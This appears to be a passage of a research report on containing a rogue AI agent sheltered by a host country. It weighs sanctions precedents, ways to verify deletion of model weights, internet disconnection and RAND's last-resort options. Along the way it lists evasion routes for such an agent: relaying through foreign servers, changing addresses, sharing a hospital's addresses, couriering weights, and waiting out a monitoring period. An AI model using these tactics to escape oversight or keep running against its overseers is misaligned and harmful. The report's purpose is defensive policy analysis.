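where *p* is the chance that sanctions continue if it refuses, *q* is the chance that they continue even if it complies, *H* is the harm they would do, and *G* is the cost of giving the person up.

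The African flights lowered *p*, which made refusing more attractive. But the Scottish court lowered *G* because it would try only the two men, and the automatic suspension lowered *q*. Gaddafi had been offering roughly these terms since 1994, so in 1998 the United States and Britain changed their positions more than he did. Libya gave up two of its own intelligence agents and later paid a large sum, so Middle East Forum's *The Lockerbie Endgame* is too harsh on the sanctions when it treats the result as Gaddafi's escape, though he did stay in power.

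### The Taliban and Osama bin Laden

In August 1998 al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, killing 224 people. The United States indicted al-Qaeda's leader, Osama bin Laden, who was living in Afghanistan as a guest of the Taliban. In October 1999 the Security Council voted unanimously for Resolution 1267, demanding that the Taliban hand him over (United Nations, *Security Council Demands That Taliban Turn Over Usama bin Laden*, 1999). When the Taliban missed the 14 November deadline, all countries had to freeze Taliban funds and ground Taliban aircraft.

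The UN Security Council demanded that the Taliban hand over bin Laden, either to the United States or to another country that would arrest him and bring him to justice. The Taliban said that they had not seen enough evidence and proposed that Islamic judges try him. In December 2000, the Council passed Resolution 1333, which added an arms embargo and required the Taliban to close terrorist training camps. They still refused to hand him over, both then and after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The United States invaded Afghanistan that October.

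The Taliban government was already so isolated that other countries had little to take away from it. Only Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates recognised it, and it had few aircraft and little money abroad. *How and When Do Sanctions Work?*, by Biersteker and van Bergeijk, puts the success rate of sanctions at about 33% overall, but nearly 50% where trade with the sanctioning country exceeded 10% of the target's economy. It also describes strongly ideological targets as almost impossible to coerce. In the condition above, *H* was low, and *G* was high because the Taliban's leaders would have lost support among their own followers if they had surrendered a Muslim guest. The leaders could also expect disputes over women's rights and opium to keep them isolated even if they complied.

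### Sudan and Serbia

Sudan, where bin Laden lived before moving to Afghanistan, also faced sanctions over suspects it was accused of sheltering. After gunmen tried to kill Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak, in Ethiopia in June 1995, the Security Council demanded that Sudan extradite three suspects. In 1996 the Council restricted Sudanese diplomats and approved a ban on Sudanese aircraft, but the ban never took effect. The Carnegie Endowment's *Sanctions Decade* (2000) therefore lists Sudan as a case of threatened aviation sanctions, alongside Libya and Afghanistan, where such sanctions were imposed.

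Sudan never handed over the three men. But in May 1996, after American, Egyptian and Saudi pressure, it made bin Laden leave, and he flew to Afghanistan, where he was harder to reach. A state that hosts an AI agent could do much the same by cancelling its contract and giving it a week to move. Foreign governments would therefore need to demand that the host shut the agent down, because the host could meet a demand to stop sheltering it by sending it somewhere even harder to reach.

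Serbia gave up its former president, Slobodan Milošević, mainly in return for aid. A UN war crimes tribunal indicted him in May 1999 over atrocities in Kosovo, but he controlled the government that would have had to hand him over until he fell from power in October 2000. The US Congress made further aid depend on progress by 31 March 2001, and Serbian police arrested him on 1 April. The Serbian government flew him to The Hague on 28 June, one day before a conference at which donors pledged about $1.3 billion. *G* was low because the new leaders were his opponents, although the Yugoslav president objected to the transfer and the constitutional court had suspended the decree that allowed it.

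| Host | What it could lose | How firmly others acted | How it could comply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libya | Flights, investment and oil equipment | Firmly until about 1997 | Send two men to a limited trial abroad | Surrendered them after seven years |
| Taliban | Very little | Firmly on paper, but Pakistan kept helping | Send bin Laden abroad, which its leaders would not accept | Refused |
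| Sudan | Diplomatic contact and flights | The flight ban never took effect | Find and extradite three men | Never produced them, but expelled bin Laden |
| Serbia | About $1.3 billion in aid | Donors largely agreed | Send a defeated rival to a UN court | Surrendered him |

The main demand named particular people in all four cases, so a specific demand isn't enough. Libya and Serbia also stood to gain something they valued more than the men, and could comply without endangering their leaders.

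### How often sanctions work

The best-known figures on how often sanctions succeed come from Gary Hufbauer and his colleagues, who counted 40 successes in 115 cases between 1914 and 1990, or about 35%. They define sanctions as a government's deliberate withdrawal of normal trade or finance, or a threat to withdraw it, for foreign policy purposes. They score each case from 1 to 4 on how far the target met the demand and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed, and count it as a success if the two scores multiplied together come to at least 9.

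The political scientist Robert Pape checked those 40 cases in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997) and accepted only five as successes, which lowers the rate to about 4%. He counted a success only if the target gave way on a significant part of the demand after sanctions were threatened or used, and nothing else explained the outcome better. Of the other 35 cases, he attributed 18 to military force, found that the target had never conceded in eight, classed six as ordinary trade disputes, and judged three unclear. Kimberly Ann Elliott, one of Hufbauer's co-authors, replied that sanctions can still be useful alongside force.

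The Targeted Sanctions Consortium studied UN sanctions aimed at particular people, goods or activities. *Designing United Nations Targeted Sanctions* (Biersteker, Eckert and Tourinho, 2012) describes the consortium as a group of more than 40 scholars and practitioners. The consortium distinguishes three aims of sanctions: to coerce a target into changing its behaviour, to constrain what it can do, and to signal disapproval to it and others. Biersteker and van Bergeijk report that UN sanctions achieved coercion 10% of the time, and constraint or signalling 27% of the time.

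A broader definition of success gives a higher rate. In *Refinement and Reform in UN Sanctions*, Cortright, Lopez and Gerber (2001) counted sanctions as at least partly effective if they produced even partial compliance, helped lasting negotiations or weakened an abusive government's military. Five of 14 cases qualified, including Libya.

These rates may understate what sanctions can do, because a target that gives in to a threat alone may never enter the records. The rates also cover other demands, many of them harder to meet than handing over a suspect. Biersteker and van Bergeijk cite the demand that Libya surrender the two men as an example of the narrow kind that targets are more likely to accept. They also find that about 40% of successes come in the first year, while most failures last more than three years. Libya was an exception because it gave in only after seven years, and a rogue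 agent could do a great deal in that time.

### Proving that an AI has been surrendered

No state is known to have faced sanctions for sheltering an AI agent. If one did, foreign governments could demand that it switch off specific servers, but they would find it harder to tell whether it had complied.

When the Lockerbie suspects landed in the Netherlands, everyone could see that Libya no longer had them. But a country that wiped an AI agent's servers could still have a copy of the weights, and even an honest government might not know about every copy the agent had made.

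Inspections would reduce doubt about whether the host has hidden a copy of the AI, but probably not remove it. Suppose foreign officials think there is a 50% chance that the host has hidden a copy, and that inspectors would find a hidden copy 60% of the time. If the inspectors find nothing, the chance of a hidden copy falls to 29%. A second, equally thorough and independent search that finds nothing lowers it to 14%.

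Doubt of this kind can keep sanctions in place after a country has complied. Iraq secretly destroyed most of its banned weapons in 1991 but kept too few records to convince UN inspectors. The main sanctions lasted until 2003, when the United States invaded, partly over weapons Iraq no longer had. American officials had also suggested that they would not support lifting the sanctions while Saddam Hussein stayed in power, which gave him less reason to cooperate.

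The same doubt would raise *q*, the chance that sanctions continue after the host complies. Suppose sanctions would cost the host $1 billion, giving up the agent would cost it $300 million, and *p* is 0.9. If *q* is 0.1, as it might be for a human suspect, complying reduces the host's expected losses from sanctions by $800 million. That is more than the $300 million cost of giving up the agent, so the host complies. If doubts about copies raise *q* to 0.7, complying reduces those losses by only $200 million, and the host refuses.

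Sanctions relief would also be hard to time. If foreign governments lifted sanctions as soon as the servers were shut down, the host could restart the agent a month later, but if they waited until they were certain it was gone for good, the host would have no reason to cooperate. A copy of the agent in another country might attack a bank the week after the shutdown, and officials could wrongly conclude that the host had cheated.

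### What could stand in for surrender

Libya's agreement in December 2003 to dismantle its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes under inspection is a more useful model than the Lockerbie handover. The first foreign teams found more nuclear activity than they had expected. Inspectors of an AI data centre could check which programs were running, copy the logs, watch technicians wipe the disks and return without notice. However, unlike uranium enrichment equipment, a copy of the AI's weights can fit on a pocket-sized drive.

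The host might fear that inspectors would spy on its own AI projects, as American intelligence used UN inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on its government. The Lockerbie deal offers a partial remedy. Inspectors could promise to examine only the listed machines, as Britain and the United States promised to question the suspects only about the bombing. A neutral country could supply the inspectors or hold the seized servers.

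The host could let inspectors lock the agent's chips in a room with cameras and tamper-proof seals, or ship them abroad. This would not prove that the weights are gone, but a stored copy cannot run without compute. The measure would work best where chips are scarce. It would work less well in Russia, which has enough AI servers to give up four and run the agent on others.

Foreign governments could require a quiet period, suspending sanctions after the shutdown and lifting them only if the attacks stopped. If the agent had attacked at random about once a month and were still running, there would be only about a 5% chance of three months without an attack. But an agent that knew about the deal could wait until sanctions were lifted, and so could a dishonest host. Fewer attacks would also be weak evidence about copies that had never attacked anyone.

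A host could also hand over the agent's records, the keys to its money, and people who had knowingly helped it. Foreign governments could confirm these handovers more easily than the deletion of a file, and the records could be more useful than the servers for finding other copies of the agent.

Because each step proves something different, other states could reward each one separately. Pauly shows how this worked with Libya, where UN sanctions were tied to Lockerbie and most American ones to the weapons programmes. For an AI agent, governments might ease banking restrictions when the servers stopped and keep chip exports blocked until the inspections ended. Pauly also recommends telling the target what its opponents already know, so that the target reveals less by admitting it. But a dishonest host could use a list of known servers to work out which copies of an AI agent nobody had found.

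### The veto and the problem of unity

A Security Council resolution on sanctions needs nine votes and no veto from the permanent members, which are Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States. China abstained on Resolutions 748 and 883, so the Council could sanction Libya. But a permanent member can block sanctions on its partners as well as on itself. In 2017 Russia and China vetoed sanctions on Syria over chemical weapons.

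A permanent member can also veto the lifting of sanctions, as France threatened to do over the UTA families. A host might therefore refuse to shut down an AI agent if it expected one permanent member to keep the sanctions in place over something else. The Council could reduce this risk by making the suspension automatic, as it did in Resolution 1192. But the trigger in that case was an arrival at an airport, which is easy to confirm. For an AI agent, the Secretary-General would have to decide whether inspectors had seen enough to confirm the shutdown, and the permanent members might dispute that decision.

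Governments can impose sanctions without the Council, but they need to keep one another's support. Sabatini and Isard (2025) find that differences between jurisdictions make sanctions harder to enforce and that competing goals weaken them. In 1996 the US Congress threatened European companies that did business with Libya, which angered European governments and weakened their support for the pressure on Gaddafi. An agent that robbed mainly American banks could cause a similar split between the US and Europe, especially if the host country bought European goods or sold gas to Europe.

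## Could a non-cooperating country be cut off from the internet?

An AI agent in a haven needs an internet connection to steal from people abroad or send out copies of itself. If sanctions did not persuade the host state to shut the agent down, other countries might try to cut that state off from the internet. No outside power is known to have done this to a large, well-connected country, though Ukraine asked for Russia to be disconnected in 2022. Governments can disconnect their own countries much more easily.

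### How a country is connected

The internet consists of more than 70,000 separate networks, according to LACNIC's *How Is Russia Connected To The Wider Internet?* (2022). A network may belong to a phone company, a university or a cloud provider. Each holds blocks of numerical addresses and announces to its neighbours which addresses it can reach. The neighbours pass these announcements on, so a computer in Brazil can find a route to one in Kazakhstan. If a route disappears, traffic switches to another.

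Most networks pay larger ones, called transit providers, to carry their traffic to the rest of the world. The largest, known as Tier 1 providers, carry one another's traffic for free. Networks can also swap traffic directly at exchange points, buildings where many networks connect. In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) counts more than 1,000 exchange points and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Undersea cables carry over 99% of the traffic between continents.

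The domain name system translates website names into numerical addresses. Its 13 root servers, which have nearly 2,000 copies around the world, hold the list of who runs each domain ending, such as .ru. ICANN coordinates that list, and five regional registries record who holds which numerical addresses.

| Link | Who could cut it | What would still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Transit | The providers, or governments that order them to stop | Traffic through any provider that stays |
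| Exchange points | The organisations that run them | Traffic through other exchanges, private links and transit providers |
| Cables | The countries where they land, or anyone able to damage them | Traffic over other cables, land lines and satellites |
| Satellite service | The operator, as SpaceX showed in Myanmar | Traffic over land lines and other operators' satellites |
| Names | ICANN, for a whole ending such as .ru | Traffic from anyone who knows the numerical address |
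| Addresses | The regional registry | Nearly everything, unless other networks stop accepting the routes |

The effect of cutting a connection depends on how many others the country has. Russia has more than 5,000 networks and 41 internet exchange points, and Phokeer's *How Isolated is the Russian Internet?* describes complete isolation as nearly impossible. North Korea has only four official blocks of internet addresses, and until 2017 almost all of its traffic went through one Chinese company.

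### Ukraine's request

On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine's minister for digital transformation wrote to ICANN. Fedorov (2022) wanted it to:

- revoke the endings .ru, .рф and .su;
- help cancel the certificates that browsers use to check that websites with those endings are genuine;
- shut down the root servers in Moscow and Saint Petersburg.

He also asked RIPE NCC, the registry for Europe, the Middle East and parts of Central Asia, to withdraw its Russian members' IP addresses. He hoped these measures would stop Russian propaganda.

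Both organisations refused. ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby, replied that ICANN had "no sanction-levying authority", according to Domain Incite's *ICANN says NO to Ukraine’s Big Ask*. He thought that acting against one country's domains at another's request would permanently damage trust in the system. RIPE NCC (2022) answered that it had no mandate to withdraw the addresses and had to follow Dutch law and its members' policies. It also doubted that withdrawing them would have much immediate effect on Russian traffic. Network operators use RIPE NCC's records to see where traffic comes from, so deleting entries would make it harder to decide what to block. It would also make a rogue agent harder to block, since defenders would need to know whose addresses it was using.

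*Multistakeholder Imposition of Internet Sanctions*, published on 10 March 2022 by a group of internet engineers, policy experts and politicians, examines why Ukraine's measures would have failed. Removing .ru would mainly have hurt civilians, because military networks are unlikely to depend on foreign name servers. Russia could also have set up its own root list, and if other countries had copied it, the internet might have split into systems that no longer connected reliably. Hundreds of organisations can issue certificates, some under government control. Almost any name server can store a copy of the root list, and a network that loses the right to its addresses can keep using them.

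### What happened when carriers left Russia

Some companies then cut ties with Russia on their own initiative. Cogent, an American Tier 1 provider, gave its Russian customers a day's notice that it would end service at 5 p.m. GMT on 4 March. *Cogent and Lumen curtail operations in Russia* (Madory, 2022) reports that two large carriers, VEON and Transtelecom, lost their Cogent connections within minutes of the deadline. But three days later Russia's state telecom company, Rostelecom, was still using Cogent and could also use Vodafone, Telecom Italia Sparkle, Arelion and Lumen. Lumen, the leading foreign transit provider to Russia, announced on 7 March that it would stop selling new services there.

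Much of the traffic continued because Russian carriers also connect to foreign ones outside Russia. ThousandEyes' *Russia and the Global Internet* (2022) found that Cogent was exchanging Russian traffic in Frankfurt, Stockholm and Copenhagen. Cogent's appearances in global routing tables as Rostelecom's link to the rest of the world increased by more than 140% between 8 February and 8 March.

On 11 March the London Internet Exchange acted against MegaFon, a large Russian mobile operator. A RIPE article, republished by LACNIC, tracked routes that had passed through MegaFon's connection there. Afterwards, about a quarter still went through MegaFon, and the rest moved to other carriers. The destinations remained reachable.

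Measurements of speed were mixed. LACNIC saw delays at Rostelecom and Transtelecom begin to rise and fall daily, often a sign of congestion. The Internet Society's *Two Months of War* (2022) reported that losing access to exchange points had increased delays and costs for some Russian providers. But *Internet Performance in the 2022 Conflict in Ukraine* (Mizrahi, 2022) found that performance in Russia improved overall during the first two months of the war, while Ukraine's got much worse. These findings are compatible, because some routes can slow down while the average gets faster.

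Russia became less connected over time. By July 2022, the number of foreign networks exchanging traffic directly with Russian ones had fallen by 30%, from 3,333 to 2,329, according to Phokeer. The number of foreign transit providers fell from 157 to 117, but an AI agent in Russia would need only one of them to reach the rest of the internet.

A fuller blockade would also affect other countries. VEON and Transtelecom carry traffic for Kazakhstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan, and Madory expected Cogent's eventual break with Rostelecom to affect Iran, Azerbaijan and Belarus. Some of Russia's neighbours might be willing to help find copies of an agent, but they would have less reason to help if the blockade cut their connections.

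### North Korea's outages

North Korea went offline for nine and a half hours in December 2014, days after the United States blamed it for hacking Sony Pictures. *N.Korea's Internet collapses after Sony hack* (Biddle, 2014) quoted an analyst at Dyn Research who said the cause could have been an attack, a technical failure or a decision to cut the connection. At the time, all the country's internet traffic went through China Unicom, so that company or the Chinese government could have disconnected it. *Russia Provides New Internet Connection to North Korea* (38 North, 2017) reported that a Russian company, TransTeleCom, added a second link in October 2017.

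In January 2022, one person disrupted both links from his home in Florida. Alejandro Caceres, an American security specialist whom North Korean spies had targeted the year before, overloaded the country's servers and routers with traffic by exploiting known flaws that nobody had fixed. Bitdefender reports that the whole country was unreachable for some hours. According to *A Vigilante Hacker Took Down North Korea’s Internet*, a Wired article reposted by HITB, he kept its public websites down for more than a week. Another outage affected both links in June 2025, but researchers quoted in The Star's *Experts* (2025) suspected an internal fault.

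These outages were short and affected the part of North Korea's internet that outsiders can see most easily. Aben, writing for RIPE Labs, noticed that two blocks of addresses assigned to China went offline in a pattern similar to that of North Korea's four official blocks. North Koreans probably use those two blocks too, so a foreign government that blocked only the official addresses would miss them. Many North Korean hackers and IT workers also live abroad, where an outage in Pyongyang does not disconnect them.

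### Countries that disconnect themselves

Iran's government controls the country's international gateways, so it can impose the kind of cutoff that outsiders could not impose on Russia. In June 2025, during a war with Israel, it cut most Iranians off from the global internet for several days and said this would hinder Israeli cyberattacks. In January 2026, it imposed a longer shutdown during nationwide protests. Iran has spent years building a domestic network meant to keep banks and government offices working without foreign links, but the January shutdown also disrupted some domestic services. Officials and other approved users kept some access to the global internet.

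Russia wants a similar ability. A 2019 law requires Russian carriers to install equipment that lets the state filter and redirect traffic, and to take part in exercises. Phokeer finds little evidence, beyond the accompanying outages, to confirm or explain reported attempts to disconnect the country. In December 2024, people in Dagestan, Chechnya and Ingushetia lost access to many foreign services during an apparent regional test.

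A foreign blockade would do less harm to a state that can run its own network in isolation. Such a state can also choose who uses any remaining foreign links. A government sponsoring a rogue AI agent could reserve a link for it while ordinary people stayed offline, and cutting that link might also cut the government's diplomatic communications.

### A blocklist instead of a blockade

*Multistakeholder Imposition of Internet Sanctions* opposed disconnecting whole populations, because that would leave people with only the information their own government gave them. It proposed that a small body of internet specialists decide by consensus which addresses and domain names to sanction, beginning with those of the Russian military and its propaganda outlets. The body would publish the list in a format that routers and name servers can read, and network operators could choose to use it, as they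 already do with lists of spammers. The signatories included three members of the European Parliament and ICANN's founding president, Mike Roberts.

Access Now (2022) and other civil liberties groups also warned President Biden in a letter that broad disconnection would hurt Russians who were organising against the war or trying to report on it honestly. Andrew Sullivan, then head of the Internet Society, thought disconnecting another country was as wrong as disconnecting one's own.

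Some people who run networks objected even to the narrower plan. On an operators' mailing list, Mel Beckman asked what counted as a "propaganda agency" and whether a political party might. In *The role of Internet governance in sanctions*, deleskie (2022) agreed with him and called the plan a much larger hammer than a spam list. Põder (2022), an Internet Society member in Estonia, objected in *Another proposal for "multistakeholder imposition of Internet sanctions" from Brussels/Hague* that blocking spam is different from imposing economic sanctions. Another critic, in a mailing-list thread called *Censorship*, argued that a public list helps people get around the blocking. A secret list would avoid that problem, but nobody outside could check whether it was fair.

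A rogue agent would be a better target for a blocklist than a propaganda outlet, because investigators could list the addresses of one data centre and few people would object to blocking an agent that robs banks. But blocking works only on traffic that visibly comes from a listed address. The agent could relay its messages through a rented server in another country, or move to new addresses when it saw the old ones on the list. The host could also put the agent behind the same addresses as a hospital, so that network operators could not block the agent without also blocking the hospital.

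### How much bandwidth an agent needs

Barnett's figure for the weights of the top published models is about a terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes. The time needed to send a file is

**seconds = bytes × 8 ÷ bits per second**

At 100 megabits a second, a good home connection, a terabyte takes 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours.

| Speed of the connection | Time to send the weights | Time to send a 1,000-character command |
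|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | Less than a thousandth of a second |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | Less than a thousandth of a second |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | Less than a hundredth of a second |
| 64 kilobits a second, slightly faster than a dial-up modem | 4 years | An eighth of a second |

Slowing a country's connection would make it harder for an agent to copy itself but would hardly affect its ability to give orders. If an agent writes 50 tokens a second, or about 200 characters, it produces 1,600 bits a second, so a connection of one megabit per second could carry the output of about 600 agents. Reading ordinary web pages would be slower, since a 2.5-megabyte page would take 20 seconds to load at that speed. But a cryptocurrency transfer is usually well under a kilobyte, so an agent could still move stolen money over a very slow connection.

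In the reservoir example, a haven sent out 100 new copies a week and the population outside settled at 500. A 100-megabit line could carry only about 7.5 full copies a week, which would cut that population to 38. But the line's capacity stops being a limit once the weights are stored abroad, because the haven can then start another copy by sending a short command to a foreign server. A courier could also carry the weights across the border. Carrying a one-terabyte drive on a ten-hour journey moves data at an average of 222 megabits a second, more than twice as fast as the line.

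Partial isolation might make hosting an agent more attractive. If the government owned the only good foreign connection, the agent could not easily move its weights abroad without permission and would need the government's help to reach foreign victims, so the host would have more control over it. A complete cut would stop the agent from robbing anyone abroad. If it still needed money, it would have to look for it inside the host country, which would give the authorities a strong reason to shut it down. Copies already running abroad would continue in either case.

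### RAND's last-resort options

Vermeer considers a much worse emergency than one agent in a haven. He assumes that a rogue AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and threatens an imminent catastrophe. He examines three responses that the United States might be able to carry out quickly and alone, leaving out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre.

**A global internet shutdown** could target routes, names or physical connections. Vermeer finds problems with all three:

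- To stop traffic at the level of routes, nearly all the Tier 1 providers would have to withdraw their announcements at the same time. Most are probably based outside the United States, and automatic systems might reverse the change. A capable AI might also find routes through smaller networks.
- Names look easier, because American organisations run nine of the 12 groups of root servers and the other three are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But many networks keep copies of the root list, so most name lookups would start failing only after about a day. An AI could avoid the problem by using numerical addresses.
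- Disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchange points and key groups of cables could disrupt most traffic. Private links and satellites would still carry some of it, and disconnecting every exchange would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites.

A shutdown would also disrupt banks, hospitals and emergency services. It might contain the AI, but people would still have to find and delete the remaining copies without using the internet.

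**An electromagnetic pulse** could destroy the hardware the AI runs on. To create one over a wide area, the United States would detonate nuclear weapons high above the ground. Vermeer estimates that one explosion would produce a strong enough pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions, with pauses for the atmosphere to recover. By the same arithmetic, covering Russia would take about 170.

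Even then, the pulse might not work. A metal building without windows weakens it tenfold, and Barnett notes that some data centres have special shielding. The pulse might damage the power grid more than the AI. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear attack and retaliate. Vermeer thinks that if the authorities knew where the AI was running, they would do better to cut the electricity there.

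**Other AI programs** could attack the rogue one. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", which would spread between computers and use up the processing power the rogue AI needed, and "hunter/killer" programs, which would find and delete its copies. He thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other two options, but they are speculative. A hunter under tight human control might be too slow to beat an unrestrained opponent, but giving it more freedom would risk losing control of it too. The hunter's main advantage would be lawful access to whole data centres, whereas the rogue AI might have to steal computing power piece by piece.

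These options can interfere with one another. A hunter program needs a connection to reach the rogue AI's servers, so Vermeer suggests using it before restricting the internet. Foreign governments would face the same choice with a haven country, because once they cut its links, they could no longer watch the AI over the internet or try to disable it remotely.

Vermeer concludes that governments should prepare joint action before a crisis, so that each can respond quickly in its own territory. Because this plan relies on local authorities, it would help against copies in cooperating countries but not where the authorities are sheltering the agent.
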